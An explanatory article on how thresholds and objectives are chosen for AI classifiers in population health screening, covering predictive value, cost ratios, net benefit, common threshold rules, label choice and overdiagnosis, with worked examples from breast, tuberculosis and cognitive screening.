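# Choosing objectives and thresholds for AI classifiers used in population health screening

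## How a classifier screens a population and what its threshold does

Population screening means testing large numbers of people who have no symptoms of a disease to find those who probably have it and send them for further tests. Health services screen adults for breast, bowel and cervical cancer and for tuberculosis, and young children for developmental conditions such as autism. In some programmes and trials, a machine-learning classifier now does part of the sorting. The classifier takes in an X-ray image, a set of blood measurements or a parent's answers to a questionnaire and produces a numerical score. The higher the score, the more the input resembles past inputs from people who had the disease. Someone then has to choose the threshold, which is how high a score must be before the programme acts on it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who are ill but also wrongly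 flags more of the people who are well, and raising it does the reverse.

Screening can involve very large numbers of people. On 23 November 2026, Cambridge University announced the start of EDITH, a UK trial of AI in breast screening that is expected to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua).

### Screening and diagnosis

Wilson and Jungner, writing for the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1968, gave the usual definition of screening: "the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by tests that staff can apply quickly. They added that a screening test is not meant to be diagnostic. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for policy-makers, compares screening to a rough sieve that misses some people with the disease, while many of those it catches turn out to be healthy.

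Diagnosis normally begins with a complaint. A woman who goes to a doctor about a lump has chosen to seek an answer, and she is already more likely to have something wrong than a woman picked at random. A woman invited to screening has not asked for a test, feels well and almost certainly is well. In 2024/25 the English breast programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

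With numbers like these, a programme exposes more people to its harms than it can help. A false alarm in bowel screening can lead to a colonoscopy, which occasionally perforates the bowel, and WHO reports that the anxiety and poor sleep that follow a false alarm last up to three years in some people. A false all-clear does harm too, because someone who has just had a normal result may ignore a symptom that would otherwise have sent her to a doctor. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) quotes the textbook writers Raffle and Gray, "All screening programmes do harm. Some do good as well". The UK government's public guidance, *NHS screening explained*, says that because the health service approaches apparently healthy people, its professionals have a duty to help them make an informed choice and to support them throughout the process.

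### From the image to the diagnosis

EDITH offers a concrete path to follow, because one arm of the trial puts the AI first. Take a woman of 58 who attends on a day when her clinic is in that arm (the trial randomises by clinic day). A radiographer takes four standard X-ray views, and the software turns them into a score. What happens next depends on the score, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025):

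- If the score indicates a low likelihood of cancer, one human expert reads the images.
- If it indicates a high likelihood, two experts read them.
- If it indicates a very high likelihood, the images always go to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel makes the final decision.

The experts can see the AI's result while they read. Disagreement about whether to call the woman back also sends her images to arbitration.

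Most women then receive a normal result and are next invited three years later. A cancer found between a normal result and the next screen is called an interval cancer. About four in every 100 women are recalled, meaning they are asked to come back for more tests. According to Public Health Wales' *Your breast screening assessment appointment*, these women have more X-rays and usually an examination by a specialist, and most are told that they do not have cancer. If doubt remains, doctors generally take a tissue sample with a needle, and a laboratory examines it to settle the diagnosis.

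The software in EDITH therefore does not recall anyone by itself. Its thresholds determine how much human attention each set of images gets, but they can still affect how many women are recalled. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) warns that the AI may mark more areas as suspicious than human experts would, which may lead to more recalls.

Other programmes go from score to action in fewer steps. In tuberculosis screening, a person whose chest X-ray scores above the threshold generally goes on to a molecular test. With a blood test for cancer, a laboratory measures the sample, a classifier converts the measurements into a score, and a high score leads to scans. The effect of a threshold is easiest to see in this simple form, where the programme flags people who score at or above it for further tests and takes no action for those who score below it.

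A classifier's score is a probability of disease only if someone has calibrated it, which means checking that about 20% of people who score 0.2 have the disease, and so on up the scale. A score of 0.5 usually does not mean a 50% chance of disease. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI for tuberculosis screening by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes a South African comparison of 12 commercial products. With the threshold set at 0.5, the most sensitive product caught 89.1% of cases and the least sensitive caught fewer than half.

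### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Once there is a threshold, everyone in the screened population falls into one of four groups. True positives have the disease and the screener flags them. True negatives do not have it and the screener leaves them alone. False positives are people without the disease whom the screener flags. False negatives, or missed cases, are people with the disease whom it fails to flag. Four measures come from these counts:

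- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the screener flags. (Machine-learning papers often call this "recall", a word that in screening means calling someone back.)
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the screener does not flag.
- Prevalence is the share of the screened population that has the disease.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

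The pair of sensitivity and specificity that a threshold produces in a given population is its operating point. Developers tend to report these two figures. A person holding a recall letter would rather know the positive predictive value, and that depends heavily on how common the disease is:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

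When prevalence is low, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In Scientific American's *How to Understand Your Child's Screenings for Autism and Other Conditions*, the psychologist Chris Sheldrick illustrates the effect with a hypothetical questionnaire. If about one child in three has a developmental or behavioural condition, 54% of the children who screen positive have one. If an equally accurate questionnaire is used to screen for a condition that 2.8% of children have, the estimate for autism when he wrote, the figure drops to about 8%.

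Sheldrick also points out that the predictive value is an average over everyone flagged, including those with very high scores. In his example, 73 children score exactly at the threshold and 35 of them (48%) have a condition, compared with 54% of all flagged children. A family whose child only just reaches the threshold therefore has somewhat less reason to worry than the average family of a flagged child.

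### 100,000 people and two thresholds

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 800 have the disease. These numbers are invented, but the 0.8% prevalence is close to the rate at which the English breast programme finds cancers. The programme has one classifier and is choosing between a lower threshold, A, and a higher threshold, B.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
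| Specificity | 94% | 97% |
| Cases found | 720 | 640 |
| Cases missed | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy people flagged | 5,952 | 2,976 |
| Healthy people not flagged | 93,248 | 96,224 |
| Everyone flagged | 6,672 | 3,616 |
| Positive predictive value | 10.8% | 17.7% |

A specificity of 94% sounds high, but 6% of 99,200 healthy people is 5,952 people, more than eight for every case that threshold A finds. Even with B, more than four in five of those flagged are healthy. (The English breast programme does better than either. NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening* puts it at 4 people in 100 needing further tests, of whom 1 has cancer.)

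Choosing A over B finds 80 more people with the disease and flags 2,976 more people without it, which is about 37 extra false positives for each extra case found. A programme's exchange rate is the number of extra false positives it accepts to find one more case.

The programme cannot tell from the table whether 37 is too many. A larger validation study would measure the sensitivities and specificities more precisely, but would not help the programme choose between its options. It would help to know how much longer people live if screening finds the disease early, how many of the follow-up tests cause injury, and how long the anxiety lasts. But two people could accept all of that evidence and still disagree about whether sparing 37 healthy people a recall matters more than finding one case sooner.

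### Why the AUC cannot choose

Studies of classifiers usually report one figure first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. In the example, threshold A is the point with a 6% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, and threshold B is the point with a 3% false-positive rate and 80% sensitivity. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial, interprets the AUC as the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

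A and B are two settings of one classifier, so they lie on the same curve and have the same AUC, which means the AUC cannot help a programme choose between them. The AUC is not always a safe way to choose between products either. Chen and colleagues note that products with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the point where a programme will operate. In the South African comparison, with every product set to catch about 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 32.5% to 67.7%. The AUC also ignores prevalence, a gap that *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* identifies in the standard metrics generally.

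There are formulas that do pick a threshold. A popular one maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It scores A at 0.84 and B at 0.77, so it selects A. Another obvious rule is to maximise accuracy, the share of all people whom the screener classifies correctly. That comes to 94.0% for A and 96.9% for B, so it selects B. (Flagging nobody at all would score 99.2%.)

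The two rules disagree because they weigh missed cases against false positives differently. Accuracy treats one missed case as being as bad as one false positive. The Youden index, at this prevalence, treats one missed case as being as bad as 124 false positives, since there are 124 healthy people for every sick one. A screening committee that considered the effects on patients would be unlikely to choose either ratio. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* criticizes the Youden index for giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight and leaving out prevalence and the financial, emotional and ethical consequences of a wrong result. Analysts rarely include those consequences because they are hard to quantify. According to *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*, published in 2026, using a mathematically valid cut-off formula may still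 be questionable if nobody has justified its use.

### A value-specification problem

Value specification means stating what a system should aim at and how much each kind of error counts against it. A classifier can learn from mammograms what tumours look like, but not how many healthy women a programme should be willing to frighten to find one more tumour. People have to make that judgement, and they make it even if they never discuss it. Picking A over B implies that finding one more case is worth at least 37 more false positives, and picking B implies that it is not.

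Besides choosing a threshold, a programme has to decide what counts as a case, how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and who makes that judgement.

A screening programme must first define a case, because sensitivity and specificity can only be measured against a label, the recorded outcome that stands for "has the disease" in training and testing. A breast programme, for instance, has to decide whether to count a tumour so slow-growing that it would never have harmed the woman (finding one is overdiagnosis). The choice of label can also change which product ranks highest. Chen and colleagues cite a study of migrants in which one tuberculosis product came first when the target was laboratory-confirmed disease, and another when the target was an X-ray that experts judged abnormal.

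The weighing of errors is the exchange rate, and there is an exact relation between it and the best threshold for a calibrated score.

The choice of trade-off could rest with a national committee, the radiologists, the people who will receive the recall letters, or the company that sells the software. Chen and colleagues call the trade-offs "normative program decisions" and want affected communities and the people who run the programmes to take part in them. They also observe that vendors control the score scales and default cut-offs, so a programme that keeps a product's default settings lets the manufacturer choose the trade-off.

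## How the costs of errors fix a threshold

Suppose a person has probability p of having the disease, and assume for now that the programme knows p. If it flags her, there is a 1 − p chance that she is healthy and will have been put through tests she did not need. If it takes no action, there is a p chance that it has missed a case. Let C_FN be the cost of a missed case, which is how much worse off a sick person is if the programme misses her than she would be if it found her. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which is how much worse off a healthy person is if the programme flags her than she would be if it did not. Both costs include any kind of harm.

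The expected cost of flagging her is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of taking no action is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

$$p \times C_{FN} > (1-p) \times C_{FP}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a missed case to the cost of a false alarm, R = C_FN/C_FP, and equals 1/(1 + R). If missing a case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the programme should flag everyone with at least a 10% chance of disease. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. R is also the number of false positives the programme accepts per case among people exactly at the threshold. At a 10% threshold, one in ten of these people has the disease, so flagging them produces nine false positives for each case.

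In medicine, this rule comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it for treatment decisions. In their version, B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. These correspond to C_FN and C_FP. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + B/H). Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the rule to a doctor who can also order another test. There are then two thresholds, and the doctor tests only patients whose probability of disease falls between them.

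### Where the ratio comes from

Evidence about a treatment's benefits and harms can sometimes largely determine the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it a stroke or a serious bleed. If those side effects are as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk is above 10%, because at 10% it prevents heart attacks in 1% of people and harms the same number. A drug with the same side effects that cut the risk by a fifth would lower the threshold to 5%. Similarly, in screening, if early treatment does little for people with the disease, missing them does little harm, and the threshold should be high.

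Costs in money can also set a threshold. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, uses a deliberately simple model of screening with a wearable sensor for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. A missed case costs more when the person's risk of stroke is higher, so the threshold falls from 0.381 at an annual stroke risk of 2.5% to 0.293 at 3.7% and 0.218 at 5.5%. These thresholds correspond to exchange rates of about 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6 false alarms per missed case.

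More often somebody has to make a judgement, which is easier in familiar units. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking a urologist how many men he would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The urologist in their example says ten, which implies a threshold of 10%. He would not biopsy anyone with a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

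Clinicians can differ even more than that in the thresholds they choose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports discussions with clinicians from several countries about a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The thresholds they considered reasonable for performing more extensive surgery ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations to treat one cancer properly, while one who uses 40% accepts only 1.5.

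### The same rule on the ROC curve

A programme that does not trust its scores as probabilities can apply the rule to the ROC curve instead. Suppose it lowers the threshold slightly, so that the false-positive rate rises by x and sensitivity rises by y. With prevalence π, each person screened then accounts on average for (1 − π)x more false positives and πy more cases found. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as πy × C_FN is larger than (1 − π)x × C_FP. The programme should stop where the two are equal, which is the point on the curve where the slope y/x is

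$$\text{slope} = \frac{1-\text{prevalence}}{\text{prevalence}} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) derive the same slope in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. Using decision theory to pick cut-offs for medical tests is a much older idea. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) described techniques for doing so and noted that the choice of cut-off depends on whether the physician is concerned with health costs, financial costs or the information a test provides.

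In the programme that screens 100,000 people, 800 of whom have the disease, moving from threshold B to threshold A raises sensitivity by 10 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 3 points. The average slope of the ROC curve between them is therefore about 3.3. There are 124 healthy people per sick one, and dividing 124 by 3.3 gives an exchange rate of about 37 extra false positives per extra case detected, which matches the earlier head count. This corresponds to a probability threshold of about 2.6%, so A is the better choice only for someone whose own threshold is at or below that.

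That 2.6% is also the share of people with the disease among the 3,056 whom A flags and B does not. A committee could easily overlook this, because the positive predictive value of A is 10.8%. A member who hears that about one in nine flagged people has the disease may find A quite acceptable. But B already flags most of the people who are likely to be ill, and among those whom A adds, only about one in 38 has the disease. The choice between A and B depends on that group. (If the programme could put the threshold anywhere, someone whose exchange rate was exactly 37 would do best somewhere between A and B.)

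### Net benefit

Net benefit puts cases found and false positives on one scale, so that a programme can compare several options at once:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here N is the number of people screened and p_t is the probability threshold. The last factor equals 1/R, so at an exchange rate of 9, each false positive cancels one ninth of a true positive. Net benefit is measured in true positives per person screened, so a value of 0.003 is as good as finding 3 cases per 1,000 people with no false positives.

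The table gives the net benefit of three options in the running example, per 100,000 people. Flagging nobody always scores zero.

| Exchange rate | Probability threshold | A | B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 59 | 309 | −10,222 |
| 19 | 5% | 407 | 483 | −4,421 |
| 37.2 | 2.6% | 560 | 560 | −1,867 |
| 99 | 1% | 660 | 610 | −202 |

Someone with an exchange rate below about 4.7 should prefer flagging nobody to using either A or B, while someone with a rate above about 1,170 should skip the classifier and send everyone for further tests. Few people have a rate that high, but a rate below 5 isn't absurd if the follow-up test is dangerous.

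Vickers and Elkin turned this calculation into a graph in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A decision curve plots net benefit against the probability threshold, with one line for each option. If one option has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold, the programme can adopt it without settling whose threshold is right.

Often no single option is best at every threshold. In Vickers and colleagues' prostate example, 25 of 100 men have aggressive cancer. Using a blood marker to decide whom to biopsy would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss 3 of the cancers, or about 8 biopsies avoided per cancer missed. At a 10% threshold, biopsying everyone is slightly better, with a net benefit of 16.7 per 100 men against 16.4 with the marker. At 20%, the marker is better.

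Net benefit in this form leaves out the harm of the screening test. This omission doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because everyone takes the test either way, but it does affect whether to screen at all. Vickers and colleagues account for the harm by asking how many people one would be willing to test to find a single case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 500, they subtract 1/500, or 200 per 100,000 people, from the net benefit. At an exchange rate of 9, B's net benefit falls from 309 to 109 and A's falls below zero.

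The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what exchange rate would justify current practice. Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them from the US Food and Drug Administration, used such an estimate for American mammography in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023). If experienced radiologists already operate at the best point on their ROC curve, the slope at that point implies that finding a cancer counts 162 times as much as sparing a healthy woman a recall. For European programmes, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, Fan and colleagues calculated a figure of 111.

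They then applied the European figure to a Norwegian simulation in which AI removed the least suspicious mammograms before any radiologist saw them. When the AI removed 70% of them, the recall rate fell from 3.2% to 1.2% and the detection rate from 0.61% to 0.53%, which means about 24 false positives were avoided for each cancer missed. At an exchange rate of 111, this is a loss of only about 10% on their measure of expected utility, and they think the saving in radiologists' time might make up for it. At an exchange rate of 20, it would be an improvement even without counting the time saved.

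The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that radiologists already use the best threshold. A radiologist may recall many women out of habit or fear of a lawsuit, and the calculation would count that as placing a high value on finding cancer. The result describes the trade-off in current practice, which a programme could reasonably want to change.

### The weights inside common rules

Many studies pick a threshold without mentioning costs. Their rules still imply an exchange rate, which one can work out for the running example.

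| Rule | Implied exchange rate at 0.8% prevalence | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 on a calibrated score | 1 | Nothing |
| Highest Youden index | 124 | Prevalence |
| Highest F1 score | At most about 6 | The classifier and the mix of people screened |
| Fixed sensitivity or fixed specificity | 124 divided by the slope of the ROC curve at that point | Prevalence and the shape of the curve |
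| Cap on referrals | (1 − p)/p, where p is the risk of the last person referred | Capacity and the number of people screened |

Software often applies a cut-off of 0.5 by default. On a calibrated score, this cut-off maximises accuracy, but it is the right threshold only if R = 1, meaning that a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the comparison of criminal sentencing, where maximising accuracy would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In screening for a rare disease, hardly anyone's estimated risk reaches 50% after one cheap test, so a programme using this cut-off would flag almost nobody.

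**The Youden index.** Youden wrote in 1950 that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half the population has the disease. The index sets R at (1 − prevalence)/prevalence, which puts the probability threshold at the prevalence. A missed case therefore counts as three false positives at a prevalence of 25%, while a false positive counts as three missed cases at 75%. If the disease in the running example became half as common, R would rise from 124 to 249, although the disease would be no more dangerous and the follow-up tests no safer. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who considers a missed lung cancer worse in a woman than in a man because fewer women have the disease.

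Smits defends the Youden index for low-prevalence populations where a positive screen leads only to a doctor's appointment, because a very high R may be about right there. But a programme would have to establish that before relying on the index. Rousson and Zumbrunn show the harm a poorly matched cut-off can do, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The Youden index put the cut-off at 0.306. For anyone whose own threshold was much higher or lower, using that cut-off was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

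**F1** is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Machine-learning researchers like it for rare conditions because true negatives do not inflate it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) that, with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The implied R is therefore 2/F1 − 1, using that highest F1. R is 1 for a perfect classifier and 9 for one whose best F1 is 0.2, so a missed case counts for more when the classifier is worse. In the running example, B has an F1 of 0.29 and A has 0.19, so maximizing F1 selects B, with an implied R of at most 5.9.

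The threshold also depends on who else is in the group. Lipton and colleagues describe a person with a 10% probability of disease. The rule flags her if hers is the highest probability in the batch. If everyone else in a large batch has a probability of 50%, the threshold rises to about a third and the rule does not flag her. It would be hard to explain to a patient that being called back depended on who else came that week. Van Calster and colleagues checked whether each of 32 performance measures gives the correct probabilities the best expected score, and whether it is either purely statistical or takes proper account of the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both tests.

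**Fixed sensitivity or specificity.** A target such as "find at least 90% of cancers" can require very different probability thresholds in different populations. Van Calster and colleagues object to such targets for this reason, though they grant that the targets seem reasonable at face value. Suppose the ROC curve has a slope of 2 at 90% sensitivity. The target then implies accepting 62 false positives for the last case found at a prevalence of 0.8%, but 12 at a prevalence of 4%. A fixed specificity has the same problem. It sets a healthy person's chance of a false alarm, which is useful to know, but not how many cases the programme finds in return.

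*Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* recommends working out the cost ratio that a proposed pair of sensitivity and specificity targets implies at the expected prevalence, and checking that it isn't absurd. The paper offers this check in response to the complaint that experts will never agree on the ratio. The check takes a minute and doesn't require agreement on the right value.

Under a cap on referrals, if a clinic can see 3,616 people, the programme refers the 3,616 with the highest scores, which in the running example means threshold B. If the clinic doubles its capacity, the threshold falls and the implied exchange rate rises, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad a missed case is. A cap is easier to defend than the other rules because clinic slots are limited, and giving them to the people at highest risk finds the most cases. But whoever sets the clinic's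 budget then also sets the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, perhaps without knowing it.

### A health check in Akita

A Japanese study shows several of these rules side by side. In *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures*, Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues (2026) used data from 2,650 people aged 65 or over who attended community health checks in Akita Prefecture. According to a set of tablet-based tests, 28.6% of these people had mild cognitive impairment, a state between normal ageing and dementia. The tests take about 20 minutes of a trained worker's time. The researchers wanted a classifier for choosing whom to invite for the tests, based on data the health check already collects, such as walking speed, age and years of education.

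Their best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.722. They set its thresholds on training data, then applied them to 795 people not in that data, 227 of whom were impaired. The last column below compares each row with the one above it.

| Threshold | People referred | Cases found | Cases missed | Extra false positives per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 | 61 | 166 | |
| 0.321 (highest Youden index) | 308 | 137 | 90 | 1.8 |
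| 0.169 (90% sensitivity) | 600 | 203 | 24 | 3.4 |
| Refer everyone | 795 | 227 | 0 | 7.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model was 75% accurate but missed 73% of cases. For a typical health check with 800 attendees, Kodama and colleagues estimate that the Youden threshold would lead to about 310 referrals and 103 staff hours, and the 90%-sensitivity threshold to about 600 referrals and 200 hours. Most of the municipalities can manage 300 to 350 assessments per cycle, so the Youden threshold is the only one of these that stays within that capacity and finds more than half the cases.

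Going from 308 referrals to 600 finds 66 more cases but adds 226 false positives. Judged only by the harm of these errors, 600 referrals is better than 308 if missing a case is more than 3.4 times as bad as giving a healthy person an unnecessary 20-minute test. If it is more than about seven times as bad, the programme should test everyone and do without the model. The researchers' decision curve gives a fairly similar result, with testing everyone becoming as good as using the model, or better, at a probability threshold of about 0.15, where a missed case counts as roughly six unnecessary tests. At a threshold of 0.25, where a missed case counts as three unnecessary tests, the model's net benefit was 0.113, compared with 0.047 for testing everyone.

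A ratio of seven to one seems easy to reach if finding a case helps the person, since a false positive takes 20 minutes and perhaps causes some worry. But Kodama and colleagues mention that the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, is uncertain whether cognitive screening of older adults without symptoms does more good than harm. If an early finding changes little for the person, missing it does little harm, and even 310 referrals may be too many.

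The researchers consider a 40% miss rate acceptable only if the check takes place every year, so that later rounds can find people whom earlier ones missed. Repeating the check may help less than they hope, because age, education and walking speed dominate the model and none of these changes much in a year. Someone who scores low this year will probably score low next year. The researchers also cite the 0.15 limit in advising municipalities with less capacity not to use the model at all. That doesn't seem to follow, because less capacity means a higher threshold, and their decision curve favours the model over testing everyone or no one at thresholds up to 0.60.

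The study also shows how unstable a Youden cut-off can be. An earlier version of the manuscript reported a sensitivity of 79% with a cut-off chosen on the same people used to evaluate the model. With the cut-off chosen on the training data, sensitivity was 60%.

### Limits of the formula

The formula requires probabilities, and many classifiers do not produce them. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUC unchanged because the ranking stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would then hear that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy. In the Akita study, the random forest was well calibrated, but two other models' outputs needed correction before they could be used as probabilities. Calibration can also get worse, as it did when Bench added noise to the sensor recordings. With the threshold still at 0.5, false positives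 rose from 409 to 3,746 among 15,377 recordings. A programme with an uncalibrated score can still count the extra cases and extra false positives between two thresholds on its own data, as with A and B, without using probabilities.

A second difficulty is that the costs of errors differ between people, while a screening programme usually applies one threshold to everyone, so some of the people it screens would have preferred a different one. A doctor and patient deciding on a biopsy can choose a threshold that suits that patient. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, discuss a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. His doctor might weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily growth hormone injections against the prospect that he grows little or no taller. The boy might think even a chance of two extra centimetres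 is worth it, and the insurer may disagree with both. Surveys can measure what a population prefers on average, but Yu and colleagues note that applying a group's values to an individual raises a question of autonomy.

The choice between A and B depends on whether missing a cancer is 20 times worse than a false alarm or 60 times worse. Smits argues that an exact ratio is unnecessary and that it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid. That is too optimistic for screening, because nearly everyone would agree that missing a cancer is worse, and that agreement doesn't settle the choice.

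The harms may also not all belong on one scale. Bench's model includes only money, so it counts a stroke as its cost to the health system and leaves out the resulting disability. Including the disability would mean deciding how many needle biopsies or weeks of anxiety equal one stroke, and some people will not accept that these can be compared.

People who calculate a threshold can count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula assumes that the probability of disease and the cost of missing it are independent. If a classifier predicts heart attacks, its score already includes the chance that diseased arteries will cause one, so C_FN should be the cost of a heart attack that treatment could have prevented, without discounting it again for the chance that the heart attack never happens.

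The cost of a missed case, C_FN, depends on what the classifier counts as a case. If the label in a breast screening programme includes tumours that grow too slowly to ever cause harm, missing one does not hurt the woman and may spare her an operation. Including these tumours makes the average C_FN lower than it would be for dangerous cancers alone, so the threshold should be higher.

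## What counts as a case and what counts as success

Developers train a classifier so that its scores separate people labelled as cases from everyone else, so the label fixes part of the objective before anyone discusses a threshold. Cancer screening aims to prevent deaths and serious illness, and its ideal label would identify the people whom early treatment would help. Because nobody can observe this about an individual, developers have to use something they can record instead.

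### Four labels for cancer

| Label | Who counts as a case | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's opinion | Anyone whose scan looked suspicious to a radiologist | Includes many healthy people and omits tumours the radiologist overlooked |
| Biopsy result | Anyone in whose tissue a pathologist saw cancer | Omits people who never had a biopsy and includes harmless tumours |
| Follow-up | Anyone who receives a cancer diagnosis within a set number of years | Includes tumours too small to see on the original scan, and harmless ones that a later screen found |
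| Harmful disease | Anyone whose cancer would have killed or seriously harmed them without screening | Nobody can observe this once doctors have treated the cancer |

Radiologists' opinions are the easiest labels to obtain because hospitals produce them in large numbers during routine care. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* cites false-positive rates of 32% to 50% for the areas that radiologists outline on prostate scans. Radiologists also miss up to 12% of aggressive prostate cancers during screening. A biopsy corrects many of the false positives, but it usually samples only the areas a radiologist already suspected. About 20% of prostate tumours are barely visible or invisible on a scan. Pathologists can find them by examining the whole prostate, but only in men who have had it removed, and those men poorly represent the men a programme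 would screen.

Many breast screening studies count only screen-detected cancers, meaning those that a biopsy confirmed after radiologists recalled the woman. Others wait several years and add the cancers that screening missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google mammography system tested on UK screening images had a sensitivity of 0.913 against screen-detected cancers but only 0.541 against all cancers found within 39 months.

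The choice of label can change the result of a comparison between AI and humans. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 2,041 cancers, including interval cancers. At one of the thresholds tested, the AI and the first human reader each found 1,301 of them. The human found 85.3% of the screen-detected cancers and the AI 78.6%, but the human had flagged 6.9% of the interval cancers and the AI 24.7%. Counting only screen-detected cancers would therefore have made the AI look worse. It would also have given the existing process of combined human reading a score of 100%, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if that process found it.

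Longer follow-up fixes this problem but not all the others. Of the 2,001 cancers in the Google study, only 336 were interval cancers. Screening found the other 1,665, either at the original visit or at the next one about three years later, and some of those might never have caused harm.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the discovery of a real cancer that would never have caused harm. Unlike a woman with a false positive, who eventually learns that she is healthy, a woman with an overdiagnosed tumour has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy, and she will probably believe that screening saved her life. Her doctors can't tell her otherwise, because they don't know which of their patients were overdiagnosed.

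Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis in a population, though. If screening finds dangerous tumours while they are small, each extra small tumour found should mean one fewer large tumour later. Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in Health Policy*, applied this reasoning to Denmark, which introduced breast screening for most women aged 50 to 69 between 2007 and 2010. They estimate that screening increased detection of tumours under 2 cm by 99 per 100,000 women per year and reduced detection of larger tumours by 41. The other 58 small tumours had no matching fall in large ones, which gives an overdiagnosis rate of 59%.

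The 59% is a share of the extra small tumours, so the share of all breast cancers would be considerably lower. The estimate also assumes that cancer rates would have stayed the same without screening. If some of the small tumours would have become large only after the data ended, the true rate is lower still.

### Adamson and Welch's argument

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, a perspective article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Adamson and Welch (2019) argue that machine learning could make overdiagnosis worse. Developers train a classifier to read tissue samples by showing it images that pathologists have sorted into "cancer" and "not cancer". A pathologist judges how cells look at one moment, but what the cells will do over the following years is what matters to the patient. The article, as quoted by Healthcare IT News, defines cancer as "a tumor destined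 to cause symptoms". Some abnormalities look like cancer under the microscope but never cause symptoms.

A classifier that perfectly reproduced the pathologists' label would call all of these cancer. Each one it found would also raise its measured sensitivity, so a developer trying to improve sensitivity has a reason to find more of them. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* adds the article's point that AI makes reading images faster and cheaper, so doctors may order more tests and find more harmless disease.

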